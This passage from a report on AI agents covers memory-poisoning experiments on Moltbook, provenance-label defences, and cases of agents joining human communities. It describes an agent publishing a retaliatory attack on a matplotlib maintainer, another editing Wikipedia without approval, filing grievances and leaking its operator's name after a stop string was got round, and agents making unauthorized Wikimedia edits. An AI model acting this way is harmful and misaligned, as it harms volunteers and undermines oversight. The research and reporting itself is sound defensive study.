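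| What the operator asked for | False post alone: saved | False post alone: failed later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: failed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review the session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

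The first row is a control. Agents that had read the post but saved nothing never failed in the new session, so the later failures came from the notes and not from gaps in the model's knowledge. In that row, no agent saved the claim without a request from the operator. The 76% failure rate applies to an agent that someone sent to a single false post and then told to review everything and save what was useful. Failure rates were between 4% and 18% with the diluted feed, which is closer to an ordinary Moltbook visit.

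Dilution mainly affected what the agents saved. The percentages imply 45 runs for each figure in the table. Across all rows, agents that had saved the claim failed in 72 of 100 runs after reading the post alone and in 18 of 31 after browsing the fuller feed, a difference that chance could explain. Web search helped more here than in the first study, cutting the highest failure rate from 75.6% to 42.2%.

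The experiment used a single model and the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, and it tested only factual claims. An agent that repeats a bad software recommendation has picked up a false belief, which is different from picking up a habit or a value. Nobody knows how often real operators ask their agents to save a whole session.

### Whether habits and values carry over

Attempts to introduce a habit on Moltbook itself have had little success. In February 2026, the research project Failure First published nine posts in six submolts over two weeks, using a new term, "decorative constraints". The posts got no upvotes and 20 comments, 18 of them automated spam, and only one commenter used the term. The trial was small, and few agents may have seen the posts, but the result fits the socialization study by Li and colleagues, in which commenting on a post had no measurable effect on an agent's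 later posts. The term *isnād* spread much further, with help from one of the site's best-known agents.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports strong social influence among agents on Chirper, where every agent has a memory, as well as homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect. The study only observed the agents, so two connected agents could be alike because one influenced the other or because they were already similar when they connected.

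An experiment can separate the effect of discussion from other causes of drift by removing the other agents. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) did this with agents on six models. Each agent started with an assigned stance, and in the control condition it saw only its own recent opinions. Opinions still moved. The spread of opinions grew to 0.60 among GPT-4.1 agents and shrank to 0.14 among Claude Opus 5 agents. In one version of the discussion, the spread for GPT-4.1 was 0.44, so talking to others seems to have kept those agents' opinions closer together. Without the control, a researcher would probably have attributed all of the drift to the discussion.

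Changes in values are also hard to score. For *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), two people and two language models rated the same 40 conversations between agents. The people's agreement with Gemini 3 Flash was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with GPT-5.2 was 0.10. A finding that agents' values drifted could therefore depend on which model did the rating.

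None of these experiments tested whether an agent treats people differently after weeks on an agent-only site, which is what matters most to an operator. Testing this would require two groups of identical agents that do the same work elsewhere, with only one group reading the site.

### Models trained on agents' posts

Agents' posts can change a model's weights if a developer later trains the model on them. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at three strengths, using about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They did the same with an equal number of samples from Reddit.

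They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. They also used a language model to score other answers for alignment, meaning roughly whether those answers avoided harmful or hostile views.

| Training | Correct on TruthfulQA | Alignment score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
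| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 86.9 |

Training on Moltbook posts halved the model's accuracy, but training on Reddit lowered it nearly as much. Alignment scores did not decline steadily with more Moltbook training, and the most heavily trained Moltbook model scored almost as well as the original. The margins of error for the two medium models also exceed 15 points either way.

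Brach and colleagues conclude that the loss of truthfulness comes from social media text in general. Other kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles, might have the same effect, but they did not test any. Either way, the experiment is no evidence that agents' posts are worse training material than people's.

### Remedies and their cost

Zhang and colleagues suggested running heartbeats in separate sessions and recording the source of each memory, but tested neither. A separate session should keep posts out of the operator's conversation, as long as the agent doesn't save them to a shared file. OpenClaw offered this option in its earlier documentation, mainly to avoid sending the whole conversation to the model at each heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced heartbeats. The default job still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's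 main conversation, so posts can still directly affect the operator's work unless the operator changes the setting.

OpenClaw has done more to protect long-term memory. Its software now labels each entry with its origin, such as the owner or an untrusted source like a web page, and stores the label where the model can't edit it. The automatic process can't add entries from untrusted sources or heartbeat sessions to MEMORY.md. The labelling depends on each tool marking its output as coming from the network, so whether it covers a Moltbook visit depends on how the agent fetches the feed. The documentation gives no measurements of how well the system works.

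Motwani (2026) tested a similar design in *Ask, Forget, Repair*. Six models each played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, in which outside documents contained 150 false details or unwanted instructions. Motwani counted how many of these later led to a wrong action, such as a payment to the wrong account. In one condition, the model could see a label on each memory. In another, the software also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not trigger an action unless the user confirmed it.

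| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models but had little effect on Llama. The 5% that remained under enforcement came from the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, Llama's figure rose to 15%. The first column suggests that some newer models are more careful about what they save. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only 6% of the planted items, although the test differs too much from Zhang and colleagues' for a direct comparison with Haiku 4.5.

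Even when no document contained anything false, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the models completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% with no defence to 86% for every model. The assistant needed 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and under enforcement it typically had to ask the user one question for each. Labels without enforcement were more disruptive for the careful models, which completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user. These models asked again because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and marked the result untrusted.

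Labels also made it possible to remove planted items from memory afterwards. When Motwani withdrew the bad documents at the end of a run, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that a model had saved stayed in memory without labels, and none did with labels. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were lost along with the planted ones, and the planted texts weren't designed to get around the defence.

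These results are more reassuring about payments than about opinions and habits. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had only untrusted memories, it never acted on them, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts. A Moltbook agent influences its operator mostly through text like these drafts. A trust label also records only how a memory arrived, so, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out, it doesn't establish whether the memory is accurate.

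The persona file, SOUL.md, has the least protection. *Memory architecture* lists instruction files as writable only by humans, and OpenClaw always loads them without the origin check it applies to MEMORY.md. Yet the SOUL.md template invites the agent to edit its own persona. An operator can block edits to the file, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* did, but that study had no comparison group with an editable file, so the benefit is unknown.

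## What happened when agents joined human communities

In early 2026, two OpenClaw agents tried to contribute to human communities. One offered code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, and the other wrote articles for Wikipedia. Volunteers turned both away, and the agents accused the volunteers of betraying their own communities' principles. Both agents had also used Moltbook, but that doesn't establish that the site caused their behavior.

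### A refused contribution to matplotlib

Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month, and volunteers maintain it. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, described the case in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In the opening of the first post, which jmason (2026) reproduces, he wrote that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions to many open-source projects and that reviewers were struggling to keep up. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

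Fuqua recounts in *agentic smack down* that on 10 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request, a set of edited files that a maintainer can merge into the project or refuse. The account belonged to an agent named MJ Rathbun. Its edit replaced a function for combining columns of numbers with a faster equivalent in three files. In its log, *Two Hours of War* (2026), Rathbun reported a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

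Shambaugh had written the request that Rathbun was answering. He had found the possible speed-up, described the solution and run the benchmarks. He says this work took longer than making the change himself would have. He deliberately left the change to someone else. Willison notes that the request had the label "Good first issue", which maintainers put on small tasks so that beginners can learn how the project works. Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

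By its own account, Rathbun published an attack on Shambaugh within two hours of submitting the code. It had looked up his record on GitHub and found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted, including one with a 25% speed-up. In an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy. Rathbun then linked to the article in a comment under the closed pull request. The comment, which Willison quotes, ended "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The lessons in Rathbun's log included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

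Shambaugh replied politely in the same thread. He explained what the beginners' tasks were for and wrote that responsibility for an agent's conduct "rests on whoever deployed it". He added that personal attacks of this kind would normally lead to an immediate ban, and that a contributor who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation. Rathbun then published an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The log and the apology are both dated 11 February, so the agent resolved to fight back and apologized on the same day. It left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

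Shambaugh wrote that, in security jargon, he was the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". An agent had tried to get code into widely used software by damaging the reputation of a person who guards it. The agent failed to get the code in, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its article, though nobody has counted. Ars Technica then reported on the case using quotations that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the story.

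### Who decided to attack

The operator came forward anonymously after about six days. They described Rathbun as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, to blog about its work and to set its own timers for checking GitHub. When it reported that someone had commented, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

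The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Shambaugh's copy of the statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The operator says that after the complaints arrived, their only advice was "you should act more professional". In a comment Shambaugh quotes, Rathbun wrote instead that the operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing". In both versions, the advice came after the attack. Shambaugh thought the agent's comment was too confused to rely on, because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

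The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default file describes an agent as "becoming someone". Rathbun's read "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" A section headed "Don't stand down" included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and other lines were instructions to call things out and champion free speech. The file had one general limit: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

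The first part of that limit alone should have prevented the article. But if a model classes a refusal as bullying, the instruction to push back also applies, and the file doesn't specify which takes priority. It contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks to bypass its safety training.

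He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

The GitHub record is good evidence against the last of these. Rathbun was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours in. A person would have had trouble doing the research and writing several posts of about a thousand words at that speed. Shambaugh supports the 5% by citing an early estimate that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans masquerading as bots. The 54% comes from Li's timing test, which can't detect masquerading.

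The record is much less useful for telling the other two possibilities apart, because an operator could have ordered the attack with one short message at any time in those 59 hours. Shambaugh had no logs apart from the agent's actions on GitHub. He points out that the operator was anonymous, waited six days and might have invented the persona file. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though he suspects opportunists. But the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like what an operator who wanted to cause trouble would do. His 75% is a reasonable guess, but it depends heavily on believing the operator.

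### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

The second agent, TomWikiAssist, began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. It edited and created articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and its new articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. Tom replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw. It then disclosed this on its user page and accepted responsibility there for the accuracy and sourcing of its edits.

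Wikipedia already had rules against this. Editors could not use AI to write articles from scratch, and *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that they also could not use it on talk pages, where editors settle disagreements. Automated accounts need approval before they edit at scale. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, Tom admitted that it had not applied for approval and called this a plausible interpretation of the rules.

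One editor then posted a stop string, text that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop responding. The account went quiet, and an administrator blocked it from editing. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, and a few days later the administrator used TomWikiAssist's page to ask what the agent was for. In *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its blog, TomWikiAssist recalls that the administrator also asked whether it or its operator had decided to edit Wikipedia. It answered that the operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles, and that nobody had reviewed its edits before they went live. It also gave the operator's full name.

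Another editor promptly posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. That editor later found evidence in the agent's public code that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. Meanwhile, Tom posted what amounted to a formal complaint. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, because an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots; on harassment, because of the stop string; and on personal attacks, because editors had asked who its operator was. Tom was blocked and couldn't post on the noticeboard where administrators handle such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one there for it. Instead, an administrator took away its access to the talk page.

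Tom published *The Interrogation* on 12 March. In it, Tom called the block "fair" and objected to the questions that followed, but did not mention the complaint it had made. Tom also posted on Moltbook. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) describes that post as a warning to other agents about the stop string, and The Wikipedian reports that another agent replied with sympathetic advice.

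The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial software company. He told 404 Media that important things were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He said he "might have suggested" that Tom write about the experience, so the public complaints may have been partly his idea.

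### How the agents misread the rules

Both agents knew a good deal about the communities they had joined. Rathbun could cite the open-source ideal of judging code on its merits, and Tom could cite Wikipedia's policies by name. But both applied the wording of these principles in ways that worked against what the principles were meant to do.

| Rule or principle | Its purpose | How the agent applied it | What a human newcomer would usually know |
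|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' tasks (matplotlib) | to teach people who may go on to help the project | as a request for faster code | an expert could do the task more quickly and has left it undone on purpose |
| Judging code on merit (open source) | to keep favouritism out of technical decisions | as grounds for publicly condemning a refusal | maintainers can decline working code, and asking why comes before accusing them |
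| Approval for bots (Wikipedia) | to catch faults before a program repeats them across many articles | as something it could plausibly do without | anyone running a program on somebody else's site should ask first |
| Civility (Wikipedia) | to keep volunteers willing to work together | against an insult for robots | a complaint from someone who has just broken the rules will get little sympathy |
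| Harassment (Wikipedia) | to stop people from driving others away | against an attempt to switch it off | a community may stop an automated account that has no permission to run |
| Personal attacks (Wikipedia) | to keep disputes about articles from turning into disputes about people | against questions about its operator | people will ask who is responsible for an account that breaks the rules |

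Rathbun's main argument was that matplotlib had merged Shambaugh's 25% speed-up and refused Rathbun's own 36% one. That comparison mattered little because the project needed reviewers' time and new people who might become reviewers more than it needed fast code. Rathbun's pull request took up reviewers' time without bringing in a potential reviewer. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge from anyone, but they had to spend time on the code to find that out. The time reviewers spend judging code on merit is the main argument for deciding first whose code to look at.

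One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would then have wasted their effort too, and been annoyed. Another replied that the beginner would have learned from the feedback. Shambaugh similarly argues that teaching is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". This is slightly too strong, since an OpenClaw agent can save what it learns to its files. Rathbun did write down its lessons, but within a day it had recorded two sets that contradicted each other, and nobody has shown that either set changed its later behavior.

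People also get angry when a project rejects their work, but they rarely have the energy to research a stranger's career and publish an essay about him in under two hours over a dispute about seven microseconds. An agent can do this with almost no effort, so a community can't count on the work involved to discourage someone from acting on a grudge.

Tom's case differs because the agent knew the names of rules that most newcomers have never heard of. Wikipedia's policies and the arguments about them are public, so a model can learn from them how a complaint should look. Wikipedians call it "wikilawyering" when someone argues from the letter of a policy against its purpose. A new editor who has just been blocked will usually see that the way back is to reassure the people who imposed the block, and that accusing them of three offences would do the opposite.

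The agents have grounds for complaint. Rathbun's code did what the request asked, and Shambaugh rejected it without reviewing it. An earlier version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* described the beginners' tasks as particularly suited to new contributors, without excluding AI. The current version warns that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for these tasks. So Rathbun may have had to infer part of a rule that Matplotlib has since made explicit. Shambaugh replied that Rathbun would have learned enough by reading the comments on the request or the project's guidelines.

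Tom has the better case of the two. It disclosed what it was only after volunteers raised the question, though it did so soon after. It also maintains that its edits cited verifiable sources, and The Wikipedian, which is otherwise critical, calls "Long Bets" a competent summary. The second stop string arrived just after Tom had answered an administrator's question. If Tom had been a person, an editor who insulted them and tried to silence them mid-discussion would probably have been the one in trouble. Some of what Tom says is unreliable, however. Gizmodo quotes its claim to have been editing "for weeks", but by The Wikipedian's dates its user account was less than a week old when volunteers flagged it.

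Tom's most serious grievance was that an editor had tried to identify its human operator. According to Tom, the editor asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then emailed to ask "Is this Bryan?" Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing editors' identities, which protects people from this kind of search. But Tom cited the rule on personal attacks instead, and it had already published the operator's name. The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name.

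*The Interrogation* also explains why the rules fit agents so badly. Talk pages, appeals and complaints "all presuppose someone who can be reasoned with" and who will still be there next week. So do tasks set aside for beginners. These arrangements take volunteers' time, which is worthwhile only if the person on the other side changes or stays.

Unlike most agents on Moltbook, both of these returned to answer their critics. Rathbun's operator had told it to check GitHub for mentions and respond, which probably explains much of the difference. So agents can take part in an argument when their setup shows them the replies, but they can do so without accepting correction. Rathbun apologised and made no further attacks, but it kept sending code to projects. Tom stopped editing Wikipedia because an administrator had blocked it.

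### Whether Moltbook was to blame

Rathbun is the more plausible example of Moltbook's influence, because its operator had connected it to the site early on, before the attack. The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to SOUL.md or changed, and only assumed that the agent's files had drifted while it was on Moltbook.

The text of the file gives some reason to doubt it. The free-speech line is an instruction to support the "USA 1st ammendment", and language models rarely misspell common words. A person probably typed that line and the one about a programming god. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent later added or changed others. He asked for the file's history. To settle the matter, a researcher would need dated versions of SOUL.md and a record of what the agent had read before each change.

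Rathbun's language is also weak evidence that Moltbook influenced it. In its log, Rathbun wrote about "discrimination" and "AI contributor rights", which would fit in Moltbook's posts about liberation. But people have argued about gatekeeping in open source for decades, and a model could have learned the style from those arguments.

Tom, by contrast, made its known Moltbook post after the block, so the post can't have led it to edit without permission or to complain about the editors. It is unclear whether Tom read Moltbook earlier. The post shows that agents could also use an agent-only platform to warn each other about the methods people use to stop them. There is no sign yet that any other agent acted on the warning. The evidence suggests that Tom's operator got round the stop string by changing the code.

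### The rules that communities adopted

On 20 March 2026, two weeks after volunteers flagged Tom, Wikipedia's editors adopted a broader ban on using language models "to generate or rewrite article content" anywhere in the English-language encyclopedia. The earlier rule covered only new articles. Editors may still use a model to help with translations, and they may ask one for suggestions on their own writing if they check the result and it adds no content. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

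Tom probably wasn't the main reason for Wikipedia's ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of debate and quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. Most of the problem came from people pasting in chatbot text. Editors had also been discussing agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments.

Some editors in that thread thought the old rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others pointed out that the rule was written for programs that make huge numbers of edits quickly, but an agent can work at a human pace. One argued that editors would have to deal with Tom in the same way whether Tom was an agent or a person pretending to be one.

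A less talkative account, HermeneuticMind, had appeared by 19 March. It made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Unlike Tom, it had not told people what it was, but editors suspected that it was an agent. It stopped when they confronted it, and an administrator then blocked it.

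Matplotlib began tightening its rules before Rathbun arrived. Its guide once advised people only to "be wary" of posting a model's output as comments. By November 2025, it told them not to. By June 2026, Matplotlib had banned agents from interacting with the project directly, whether by opening issues, sending pull requests or commenting. People may still use AI to understand the code or get ideas for a solution, but not to solve a problem they couldn't have solved themselves. The form for new pull requests asks whether they used AI in these permitted ways.

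Other software projects have similar rules. NumPy's *AI Policy* prohibits agents from submitting pull requests autonomously. It also tells contributors not to let AI speak for them, since developers who want to talk to a chatbot "can do so themselves". silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's and bans AI from tasks labelled easy, because their value is as a way for "a human to learn by doing". The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* likewise rejects AI-generated solutions to beginners' tasks. FiPy's *AI Policy* is less strict about how people use AI tools, but expects a human to respond to reviewers' comments.

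At least one small project changed its code of conduct because of Rathbun. The change, titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*, requires all contributions to be submitted by "identifiable human participants".

All these policies put a person between the agent and the community rather than trying to teach agents better manners. A person can learn from a review, and a project can hold a person to account. Anyone can also see how a rule spread from one project to another, which researchers have had great trouble demonstrating on Moltbook. silx says it follows NumPy's policy, and NumPy thanks the developers of SciPy, whose policy it largely copied.

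Communities can copy these rules more easily than they can enforce them. A row of crustacean emoji on Rathbun's profile revealed that it was an agent, and Tom admitted to being one when challenged. But a maintainer can't easily tell whether a contributor has read the code they submitted, and an operator can paste in an agent's replies by hand. A policy that openly rejects agents may also discourage honest agents from disclosing what they are. None of the policies has been in force long enough, or has enough published data, to show how often these problems occur.

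Wikipedia had not softened its position by the second half of the year. In June, its co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that he still did not trust AI to edit articles directly. He said newer models invented facts less often, but the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026). In October, a volunteer interviewed for IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) still defended the ban and discussed how editors' detection methods were changing.

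The most serious case of the autumn became public on 5 October, when the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests and that none were on pages general readers would see. The foundation also attributed to these agents failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) reports that it told the public it was "deeply concerned". The agents filed no complaints and wrote no blog posts about their treatment, and the foundation found their edits only because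 it looked for them.
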